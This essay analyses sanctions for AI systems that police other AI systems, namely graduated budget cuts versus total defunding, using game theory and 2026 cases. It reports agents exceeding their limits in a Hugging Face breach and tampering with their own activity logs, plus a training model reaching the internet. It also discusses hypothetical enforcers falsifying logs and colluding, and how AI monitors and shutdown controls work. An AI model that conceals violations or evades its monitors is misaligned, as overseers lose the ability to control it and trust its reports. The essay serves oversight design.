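# Partial budget cuts and total defunding as sanctions on AI enforcers

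## AI enforcers, their budgets and two ways of cutting them

An AI enforcer is an AI system, or a fleet of them, that humans fund to detect and stop other AI systems that break the rules. It needs computing power, electricity, money, data and permission to act, and for now people supply all of these. If the enforcer misbehaves, for instance by hiding violations it ought to report, its funders can threaten to withdraw everything it runs on, or to withdraw a small part at first and a larger part if the misbehaviour continues. The smaller threat may be more credible, because funders who rely on the enforcer for protection may be unwilling to shut it down, and the enforcer may know this.

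### Why some writers want AI systems to police other AI systems

The proposal grew out of an argument about evolution. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, expects AI systems to meet all three because companies and armies will run many different systems, developers will build new ones by copying and adjusting old ones, and users will adopt some far more widely than others.

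None of this requires a system to want to survive. Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other so tied into daily operations that deactivating it is inconvenient. Operators are much more likely to switch off the first, so the second remains to be copied. Systems that gather resources and influence should also spread, because they get more done for their owners, who keep using them.

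Hendrycks doubts that training and inspection alone can hold this back, since a capable system could behave well during tests and differently afterwards. He therefore proposes, among other measures, an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a body with a monopoly on legitimate force. It would be a group of AIs, set up with human help, that work together to stop any one AI from seizing too much control. The idea follows the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's argument that groups of people kept would-be tyrants down by combining against them.

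Hendrycks acknowledges that the group would be useless against an AI stronger than all its members combined, and that collusion among its members against humans would be catastrophic. He wants the group to stay dependent on people, and suggests making the AIs' spread depend on human support. A budget that humans control is probably the simplest form of such dependence. Hendrycks also concedes that humans have little to offer advanced AIs, and that AIs may eventually evolve ways around the arrangement.

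In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that competition among AI systems need not favour selfish ones while humans decide which systems get copied. They compare this selection to dog breeding, which has produced many meek and obedient animals. They accept that the danger would be grave if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

Much therefore depends on who controls the copying. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry notes that three scientists who take the evolutionary risk seriously make much the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where humans are in control, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where they are not. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), humans will, at least at first, decide which AI systems get computing resources and therefore which lineages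 grow, so on that view whoever funds the enforcer also acts as its breeder.

Controlling the money does not guarantee the traits one wants, however. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI agents work on arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Whenever one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an altered copy of one of the five most profitable. In one market they fined agents for wrong answers, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another they charged agents for the amount of text they produced and put no price on accuracy. Average accuracy there fell from 37% to 10%, because the surviving agents were those that skipped their working.

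The experiment used a toy market, and the researchers deliberately chose a case in which longer working was already known to go with better answers. Still, the result is a warning to anyone who funds an enforcer and monitors only its cost. The experiment also shows how selection differs from deterrence. A threat can only work on an enforcer that foresees the cut and changes its conduct to avoid it. These agents never learned the payment rule and had no memory, so they could not have responded to a threat. Budget cuts can change a population of enforcers even if no enforcer understands them, because some versions get fewer copies.

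### What exists today

AI systems already monitor other AI systems every day. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including every internal one in which models use tools. OpenAI tightened these safeguards after an incident in July 2026. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* reports that roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together in that incident, a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

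Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes layered monitoring. Probes look for telling patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a human should step in. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

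Monitors can also trigger a shutdown. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with a service named Control Room. Every research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. A monitoring system can send a request to terminate a job, and within 35 seconds the model can produce nothing more for it. In other designs, a person makes the final decision. Watcher, a monitor built by the AI safety company Apollo Research, passes suspicious actions to a stronger model for analysis and then to a human, who approves or rejects them (*ИИ начали защищать от ИИ*, 2026).

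These monitors are the closest thing to AI enforcers so far, but they still fall some way short. OpenAI's monitors operate only within the company, on its own models, and humans investigate the serious alerts. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. The monitored agents may also interfere. The Indian Express reports that in the Hugging Face case, about one in five of the agents tried to tamper with the records of their own activity.

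An enforcer in the full sense would have standing authority to stop AI systems belonging to many different owners. It might also know what it costs and what people would lose without it, and adjust its behaviour to protect its funding, but all of this is still hypothetical.

### The budget, and who holds it

An AI enforcer's budget here means everything humans supply that it needs to work: compute (processing power), energy, money, data and permissions. Something other than money often runs short first.

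METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI systems, needed both money and a higher speed limit to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The agents under investigation had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a fragment of a word, the unit in which AI companies meter use), and METR used AI agents to read them. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the analysis used roughly $400,000 in usage credits. METR also had to ask OpenAI, whose agents it was investigating, repeatedly to raise its speed limit, from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally to 400 million. At the original limit, METR's agents could have read only a tenth as fast for the same money.

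Several bodies may control an enforcer's budget at once. One pays, another rents out the processors, a third owns the logs that the enforcer has to read, and each of them can cut something. An enforcer's permissions can also be changed separately from its budget. In October 2026 three US government agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises the recommendations: operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, keep shutdown policies ready, and start or resume work only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The agencies were not writing about how to discipline enforcers, but an enforcer is also an AI agent, and its funders could narrow or widen its access in the same way.

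Enforcement is expensive, which gives funders an ordinary reason to trim it. OpenAI's review of its agents' recent activity covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to the company's account in The Indian Express. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that filters checking a model's output in real time can add over 20% to the cost of running the model.

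A budget can therefore shrink for reasons unrelated to the enforcer's conduct. A saving is a reduction that funders make because they have less work for the enforcer or a better use for the resources. A sanction is a reduction that they impose because of something the enforcer did, and would not have imposed otherwise. For example, cutting an enforcer from its usual 1,000 processors to 900 is a saving if its funders do it because traffic has fallen, but a sanction if they do it because the enforcer falsified a log.

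An enforcer that cannot tell whether its budget was cut as a penalty or for some other reason learns nothing from the cut about how to behave. Funders who want the enforcer to recognize a cut as a penalty need to publish a baseline, which is the budget it would have received had it behaved.

### Total defunding and the graduated cut

Total defunding ends an enforcer's whole budget at once. For example, a group of banks might pay for an enforcer to watch the AI agents that move money between them. If the banks discovered that the enforcer had been deleting records of violations, they might close its computing account, revoke its passwords and cut off its data within the hour. The payment agents would then run unwatched until the banks found a replacement.

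A graduated cut is a partial budget reduction that funders can reverse, made under a planned schedule with larger cuts for more serious or repeated offences. The same banks might have announced beforehand that a first deleted record would reduce the enforcer's computing power by 5% for a month, that a second within the year would reduce it by 15%, and that a clean month would restore the full amount. These percentages are only illustrative. After the first deletion, the enforcer would continue watching payments with 95% of its computing power. The schedule distinguishes a graduated cut from one that is merely small, because it lets the enforcer predict the penalty for another offence and the benefit of stopping.

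Partial cuts and total defunding are sanctions for an enforcer that people still want to keep and whose conduct they hope to improve. An emergency stop has a different purpose. When a monitor has Control Room end a job, the aim is to prevent harm in the next few minutes, whether or not the model learns anything from it. If an enforcer were attacking the systems it guards, its funders would have the same reason to stop it at once, whatever schedule of penalties they had published.

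### When a threat is credible

A threat is credible when the threatened party expects it to be carried out because doing so would serve the person who made it. That person's interests after the offence, including any harm they would suffer by carrying out the threat, matter much more than how angry or sincere they were beforehand.

Suppose only one technician knows how to run an employer's factory, and he has been padding his overtime by $200 a week, about $10,000 a year. The employer threatens to dismiss him if he makes another false claim. Both know that the factory loses $40,000 each day it is idle and that a successor would need three months to learn the job, so dismissing him would cost around $3.6 million. The technician therefore has little reason to believe the threat and may well keep padding his hours.

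Suppose the employer instead threatens to withhold the technician's $300 weekly bonus for any week with a false claim. The technician can expect him to do it, because it costs him almost nothing and saves him the bonus. But the threat may still be too small to deter false claims. A $300 loss outweighs a $200 gain if the employer catches most false claims, but not if he catches only half.

An enforcer may become as hard to dismiss as the technician, even without planning to. Hendrycks compared an AI that is easy to deactivate with one that is not to explain which systems spread, but the comparison also applies to disciplining enforcers. The more useful an enforcer is, the more its funders lose by switching it off, because they would be leaving themselves unguarded. The analogy with the technician is limited because he is known to want his bonus, whereas an AI enforcer would respond to the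 loss of computing power only if it pursued something that computing power helps it achieve. Funders would have to find out whether it did.

Funders choosing between total defunding and graduated cuts have to ask which threat would change the enforcer's conduct without causing losses that humans won't accept. Total defunding takes the most from the enforcer but also causes its funders the greatest losses. Small cuts cause funders little loss, but the enforcer might absorb them without changing its conduct.

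The evidence is indirect because no AI enforcer is known to have lost part or all of its budget as a punishment. It comes from theory about bargaining and contracts, experiments with people and with AI agents, and the record of governments that withheld part of the money they owed to nursing homes, aid recipients and member states of the European Union. It also comes from armies that governments reduced in stages, and from a few recent cases in which companies or officials cut off an AI system in use. How far each case applies to an AI enforcer depends on whether the enforcer shares the feature that made the sanction work or fail, such as nursing home owners' desire for income or soldiers' ability to mutiny or go home.

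## Why a threat to end all funding is often not believed

An AI enforcer can test a threat of total defunding by imagining that its funders have caught it hiding violations. The funders cannot undo the offence, so they must weigh what they would gain and lose by ending its budget. If the enforcer can predict their decision, it will know before it breaks any rule whether to take the threat seriously. Game theorists call this backward induction, which means reasoning from the last decision back to the first.

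### Weighing the cut after the offence

Let C be everything humans lose by carrying out the cut, and let B be the value of the better conduct they expect it to bring. Humans have a reason to carry out the cut only if C is less than B. Neither C nor B includes the harm the enforcer has already done, because the decision can't change it.

Under total defunding, C includes all of the enforcer's protection that is lost until something else provides it. It also includes the price of a replacement, which someone has to build or buy, test, connect to the right data and trust with permissions. An enforcer that concealed a handful of violations may still have been catching thousands of others, and funders lose that detection too when they end its budget.

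B is close to zero, because a defunded enforcer has no future conduct to improve. The main exception is when other enforcers are watching. If funders pay for ten enforcers and close one, the other nine may behave better after seeing this, and so may the successor if it learns why its predecessor was closed. But they will learn little from the example if they conclude that the funders closed this one because they could easily spare it.

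A threat to end all funding is more believable when the misconduct is grave enough to justify an emergency stop, because funders then gain by switching the enforcer off whether or not doing so deters future misconduct. An enforcer that understood this would avoid the gravest offences but could still commit any that left it worth keeping. The threat might then deter it from attacking the systems it guards but not from falsifying logs.

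The condition also assumes that funders act only on consequences, but people often punish out of anger or principle, or to show that they keep their word. A funder known for this would be harder to defy. In 2026 the US government twice cut off AI models that people were relying on. Neither model was an AI enforcer, but both cases show whom a cutoff harms and what it achieves.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

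Claude is a family of AI models made by Anthropic. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court filing in which Anthropic describes its dealings with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to the filing, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy and insisted that September on having it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

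On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes this label as normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

In a memo of 6 March to carry out the order, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same deadline to stop using them on defence work. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for mission-critical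 activities "where no viable alternative exists". At the time, no other AI company had models running on the Pentagon's classified systems.

By keeping the power to exempt activities for which the Pentagon had no alternative, Davies implicitly acknowledged C, since interrupting those activities would have harmed the Pentagon most. If funders threatened an AI enforcer with total defunding and reserved the same exemption, an enforcer without a rival could expect to qualify for it.

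Claude remained in use during the war. Former defence officials and contractors told the BBC, in a report that MyJoyOnline republished, that the department used it for research, intelligence analysis and operations against Iran. Much of this work ran through Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the company Palantir operates. Analysts fed data from Maven into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets.

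The department missed the August deadline. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources, however, said Claude was still widely used, including in operations against Iran, as late as the week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using it.

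That announcement came on 5 October, a little over seven months after Hegseth's order, when an official told the BBC that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems were "not just plug and play".

Substitutes made it possible to remove Anthropic. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified military systems within hours of Hegseth's order, and the Pentagon also signed contracts with Google and xAI. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Lockheed Martin, a large contractor, expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

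The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk, the California ruling still stands, but the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its systems and from contractors' defence work.

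On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The threat of a cutoff is weaker if judges may cancel it, and although an AI enforcer could not sue today, the company that built it could.

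### What the Pentagon gained and lost

The Pentagon carried out its threat, which shows that organizations will sometimes cut off an AI system they depend on. But the removal was slow, and the department kept using Claude until it had alternatives. A seven-month delay would leave an AI enforcer with full access for all that time, while it knew that its funders meant to end it.

The exclusion was also narrower than the word "total" suggests. According to Freedom Bunker, when CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it "for sort of war activities" or for supply chain work. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that other federal agencies were clamouring for Anthropic's cybersecurity model, Mythos, by June.

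In December Anthropic opened a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted cybersecurity teams across the US public sector. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some participants in an earlier pilot had found at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months. The participants supplied that count, and Anthropic did not publish how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed. Still, the count gives some idea of why other agencies did not want to give up Anthropic as a supplier.

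Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but there is no report that it has given up either of its two restrictions. On 20 November Michael was still complaining about uses that the company's terms of service ruled out. The company had other sources of money. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week of the designation, and in November the company raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares.

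Anthropic's refusal does not show whether it believed the threat. It may have expected the Pentagon to follow through and decided that keeping the restrictions was worth the loss.

The Pentagon may have wanted other suppliers to take notice. Judge Lin found that the designation she struck down rested on "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. That is an attempt to raise B in the condition above by frightening other suppliers. It is unclear whether this worked. OpenAI took the contract, but it said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it later had to amend its agreements.

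The comparison with an AI enforcer is limited. The Pentagon was cutting off a supplier over contract terms, and Claude had not misbehaved. Executives with shareholders, lawyers and millions of other customers decided how to respond. The case is therefore good evidence of what a buyer loses by removing an AI system it has built into its work, but almost no evidence of how an AI system would react to the threat of losing its budget.

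### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second cutoff took hours. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the government ordered the company to deny both to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

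This was formally a partial restriction, since Americans could have kept their access. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Funders who planned to cut only part of an enforcer's access could face the same problem if nobody had built controls to cut off each part separately.

The US government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the order to suspend access to Fable 5. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws, in one case obtaining code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Emil Michael says Anthropic refused to withdraw the model and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Anthropic objected that the government's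 letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and added that other public models could find the same flaws (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

Users had no warning. The Next Web reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work before they lost it. The order also took Mythos 5 away from people who defend computer systems. According to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, around 50 organisations had been using it to find and patch vulnerabilities before attackers could reach them.

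The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. The infrastructure organisations came first, probably because the country was losing the most while they lacked access.

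This time the supplier did change its conduct. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, now blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed similar commitments in a letter lifting the controls, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. However, the company had been cooperating with officials before June, so the shutdown doesn't explain all of these changes.

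The difference from the Pentagon case fits the condition. Anthropic could regain access to its customers by fixing a specific fault, so the government could expect the cut to improve the company's conduct, and B was well above zero. The Pentagon offered little comparable way back. When asked in October about Anthropic's return there, Michael said it was not up for discussion. The two demands also differed, since a company may patch a safeguard far more readily than drop a principle. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. Even so, a complete cutoff that can be reversed is a better sanction than a final one. Used on an AI enforcer, it would still leave people unprotected while it lasted.

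The June order was also easier to carry out because the harm fell mostly on other people. A British hospital that lost Fable 5 had no say in the decision, and the officials who made the decision did not have to run the hospital. A threat's credibility depends on how much the decision-maker would lose by carrying it out, which may be much less than the total loss to everyone affected. If the people who control an enforcer's budget are not the people it protects, the enforcer has more reason to believe a threat to end all its funding, which should also worry the people it protects.

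The government could threaten more convincingly after it had acted once. Michael told interviewers in October that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and pointed to June as proof that the administration would use them. Making future threats more believable is also a benefit, but its size can't be judged from the June shutdown.

A shutdown can also make the next one less harmful to buyers, because those who have since found other suppliers lose less when one is cut off. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, expects prudent buyers to split their work among several suppliers and to hesitate before building the most capable American models into critical operations. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew the same lesson when he urged his country to diversify, as Tom's Hardware reported.

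Maldonado argues that the government should have started with a milder measure, such as telling Anthropic about the flaw in confidence and giving it a fixed period to repair the safeguards. If that failed, officials could have restricted the particular behaviour or limited access to the strongest models before ordering anything like a global shutdown. She points out that the eventual settlement used one of these narrower options by bringing Mythos 5 back for a limited group first. Her argument is persuasive when the seriousness of a flaw is disputed. It would be weaker if the government had good evidence of imminent catastrophe, and Maldonado makes an exception for a credible risk of that kind.

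### Denmark without police

Claude helped soldiers and Mythos 5 helped security teams, but neither had the job of catching offenders. The closest historical case of a society losing its enforcers is probably Denmark under German occupation. The Germans did not trust the Danish police to protect them against the resistance. In September 1944 they arrested officers across the country and deported about 2,000 of them to concentration camps. Denmark then had no regular police until the occupation ended in May 1945. An improvised, unarmed watch corps took over, but it could do little unless it caught someone in the act.

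The Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenaes described what followed in *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment* (1966). Robberies in Copenhagen had already risen during the war, from about ten a year in 1939 to about ten a month in 1943. After the arrests they rose to more than a hundred a month. Thefts reported to insurance companies increased at least tenfold. Courts punished the few offenders who came before them much more harshly, but this did not make up for the small chance of being caught.

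Fraud and embezzlement did not noticeably increase. Andenaes's explanation is that the victim of such a crime usually knows who committed it once it is discovered, so the offender gains less from the absence of detectives.

Shortages, weapons in circulation and a collapsing occupation could all have pushed up crime in wartime Denmark even with the police in place. But crime rose so steeply, and so soon after the arrests, that the loss of the police was very likely a large part of the cause. For an AI enforcer, the contrast between robbery and fraud may be the most useful finding. Funders might lose little by switching off the enforcer for a while if every AI agent's actions can be traced to an owner, but C could be very large if agents are anonymous. Rule-breaking AI systems would also have to notice that the enforcer had gone, and some might do so within minutes because they can test for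 it constantly.

The German authorities carried out this total removal even though it left Denmark without police. They were protecting their own forces, and Danes suffered most of the harm from the robberies and thefts. This is an extreme example of a decision-maker whose C was far lower than the public's.

### When an enforcer would believe a total threat

A ready substitute does the most to make total defunding believable, because it shortens the time without protection. It has to be working already. OpenAI had an agreement with the Pentagon within hours, but the department still needed seven months to move everything across. Funders could keep a second enforcer running on part of the traffic, with its permissions approved and its data connected, and occasionally hand it the whole job for a day. These drills would reveal problems and show the first enforcer that the funders could manage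 without it. The substitute should be built differently, because if both enforcers run on the same model, whatever led the first to misbehave may lead the second to do the same.

A threat to end all of an enforcer's funding is also more believable if that enforcer does only a small share of the total work. If it is one of twenty and handles a twentieth of the work, the others may be able to absorb it, and all nineteen can learn from the example. The threat loses its credibility if the enforcers misbehave together, because funders would then have to end all twenty budgets and lose as much enforcement as if they had closed a single enforcer that did everything. Collusion among enforcers, which Hendrycks feared for other reasons, would therefore also protect them from being defunded.

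Funders who lack both could try to give up control of the decision, for example by signing a contract that requires the company renting out the processors to close the enforcer's account as soon as an independent audit confirms a falsified log, and bars it from reopening the account for a month. The technical side is already feasible on a small scale, as OpenAI's Control Room shows. Making sure that nobody can intervene is harder. If an official may grant exemptions, as Davies could, the threat's credibility again depends on whether the enforcer expects that official to accept the loss of protection.

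If an automatic cutoff had no exemption, a mistaken audit would leave people unguarded with no way to reverse the cutoff, and a rule-breaking AI system could try to plant false evidence to have the enforcer removed. The more people depend on an enforcer, the more reckless such a cutoff would be, and the less likely its funders are to build it. An automatic cutoff is therefore most believable for an enforcer that its funders could do without.

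## How dividing a threat makes it believable

A government that threatens to end foreign aid if the recipient misuses it has the same problem as the funders of an AI enforcer, because carrying out the threat would hurt its own interests too. The economist Thomas Schelling described a way around this in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The donor can answer each small misuse with a cut in aid too small to cripple the recipient or cause a diplomatic break.

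The recipient has more reason to believe a threat to cut aid in steps because the donor loses little by carrying it out. The donor also benefits because the first few cuts lead the recipient to expect more, which matters because it still has aid to lose. Schelling expected a few cuts to persuade a recipient that doubted the threat at first, without doing much damage. He saw a similar principle in college courses with frequent examinations, where a student's failure does not depend on one decision at the end.

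### What has to be divisible

Schelling's condition is that both the offence and the punishment must come in parts. An AI enforcer's budget can usually be cut gradually, if somebody has built the controls to do so. Many of its offences probably come in parts too. An enforcer that hides violations from its funders is likely to hide them one at a time, and the funders can remove a little computing power for each one they discover. But an enforcer that hands its access keys to a rule-breaking AI system does so all at once, which leaves the funders no smaller, earlier offence to punish.

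For such cases Schelling suggested attaching the threat to preparatory steps. In his example, a man wants to kick a dog, and one can threaten him with a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it, although his being near the dog does no harm. Funders could likewise penalise an enforcer for copying its keys to an unapproved machine or requesting permissions its work does not require. This works only if funders can see the preparation. An enforcer may also split an offence into steps too small to seem worth punishing.

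Schelling also gives an example of a sanction without a baseline. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan, announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to countries without them. But it had not decided what each country would otherwise receive, and deciding this would take judgement rather than a formula. Schelling thought the plan implausible because nobody could have checked afterwards whether the agency had added or subtracted anything.

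### Why repetition does not rescue a costly threat

Funders may deal with the same enforcer for years and so have a reputation to protect. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, found that repeated dealings are not enough to make a threat believable. Their threatener demands money from a victim but cannot commit himself to act if the victim refuses. If carrying out the threat would leave him at all worse off, he cannot extract a payment, even in a game with no final round.

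The lecture slides *Schelling on bargaining* (2005) work through a game of this kind. In each period the victim decides how much to pay, and the threatener then decides whether to carry out the threat, which ends the game. Suppose that if he carries it out, the threatener loses 10 and the victim loses 50. If the victim pays nothing, the threatener waits, because he loses nothing by waiting. The victim foresees this and keeps refusing, so each new period starts from the same position. Adding more periods doesn't help the threatener, because he cannot collect anything after ending the game.

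Shavell and Spier explicitly make the crucial assumption that the threatener cannot repeat the threat after carrying it out. Total defunding fits this assumption if funders close the enforcer permanently, no matter how many times they threaten to do so first.

The result changes if the threatener would profit by acting. In an endless game, the victim may then pay a little each period, and the threatener holds back because he expects further payments. An enforcer that cost more than its protection was worth would be in this victim's position and would have to improve to keep its funding.

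### Punishing without ending the relationship

Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, dropped the assumption that carrying out a threat must end the game. Their model has two countries. At every moment, the stronger one chooses between peace and war, and the weaker one chooses how much tribute to pay. War ends the game and, in the case relevant here, leaves both countries permanently worse off. If the stronger country can choose only between peace and all-out war, the weaker one pays nothing, because attacking would leave the stronger one worse off. This is the same outcome Shavell and Spier found.

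Schwarz and Sonin then give the stronger country a step short of war, a visible action that starts a war with some probability and otherwise leaves the game unchanged. They show that the stronger country can now collect a steady tribute worth up to nearly everything the weaker country would lose in a war.

Each side's expectations sustain the arrangement. The weaker country pays an agreed tribute. If it underpays, the stronger country takes the risky step and repeats it until full payment resumes. If the stronger country ever lets an underpayment pass, the weaker one expects it to let others pass too and stops paying. The stronger country therefore punishes underpayment to protect its future tribute.

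A hypothetical example shows why the risky step has to be small. Suppose the stronger country would receive a tribute of 10 a year if there is no war and lose 40 a year if there is. If the step has a 10% chance of causing war, the expected gain is 9 (90% of 10) and the expected loss is 4 (10% of 40), so the stronger country takes it. At a 20% chance of war, the expected gain and loss are both 8. If the step makes war certain, the stronger country would lose 40 and receive no tribute, so the weaker country can safely ignore the threat.

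With AI enforcers, humans take the place of the stronger country and the enforcer takes the place of the weaker one. Good conduct corresponds to the tribute, and total defunding to the war. Schwarz and Sonin mention that spreading the harm over several periods could replace the element of chance, and a graduated cut is closer to that version. After a small cut, humans still have an enforcer, and the enforcer still has a budget it could lose.

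Schwarz and Sonin apply the result to a manager whose only way to punish a worker is to dismiss him. The worker then needs to put in only enough effort to make the manager indifferent between dismissing and keeping him, so the worker has all the bargaining power. A manager who can also impose small penalties can get more effort, and may never have to impose one. An enforcer whose funders can only cut all of its funding is in the same position as the worker who can only be dismissed.

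They also tell the story of the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London whose superiors ordered him home after a feud with the ambassador. D'Eon held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain, and threatened to publish them unless France granted money and permission to stay. Publishing them all could have made d'Eon hated in both countries, so the king had little reason to take the threat seriously. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with short extracts and vague hints, and France granted permission to stay and an allowance. One anecdote proves little, but it illustrates how a threat that would have been ruinous to carry out all at once became believable when d'Eon carried out a small part of it.

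The model has other equilibria (stable patterns of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing course alone). In one, the weaker country never pays and the stronger one never punishes. In others, underpayment and punishment recur at regular intervals. A divisible threat can therefore be credible, but the target may still not believe it. Funders' response to an enforcer's first offence matters most, because if they overlooked the first few, the enforcer could reasonably expect them to overlook the next one, and they would then gain little by punishing it.

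Schwarz and Sonin add that the weaker party still pays nothing if the other can harm it only a fixed number of times. The last punishment has no purpose, because no further threat follows it. Both sides know this, so the punishment before it has no purpose either, and so on back to the first. Funders who permanently removed 5 units at a time from a budget of 100 would run out of cuts after twenty. If they restored the budget after a period of good conduct, there would be no last cut, so this backward reasoning would have no starting point.

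### The largest credible cut

The largest credible budget cut is the biggest one that hurts humans less than the resulting better conduct helps them.

Suppose that an enforcer starts with a budget of 100 units and that its protection at budget x is worth V(x) = 100(1 − e^(−x/25)) to humans. The first 25 units provide protection worth about 63, and the last 25 add only about 3. Protection might follow a curve like this if the enforcer checked the most suspicious activity first and spent its last units on activity that was almost certainly harmless.

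Humans lose V(100) − V(100 − k) when they cut the budget by k units. Suppose also that better conduct is worth 5 to them, that the enforcer values each unit of its budget at 1, and that humans catch 80% of its offences. If the penalty for an offence is a cut of 10 units, the enforcer expects to lose 8 by offending, so the penalty deters any offence worth less than 8 to it.

| Cut (units) | Cost to humans | Credible if better conduct is worth 5? | Offences it would deter if believed |
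|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | Yes | worth up to 8 |
| 25 | 3.1 | Yes | worth up to 20 |
| 50 | 11.7 | No | worth up to 40 |
| 100 | 98.2 | No | worth up to 80 |

Setting humans' loss equal to 5 gives the largest credible cut, k = 25 × ln(1 + 0.05e⁴), or about 33 units. With an 80% chance of detection, a cut of that size deters offences worth up to about 26 units to the enforcer. It would take away about a third of the enforcer's budget, and humans would lose about a twentieth of their protection.

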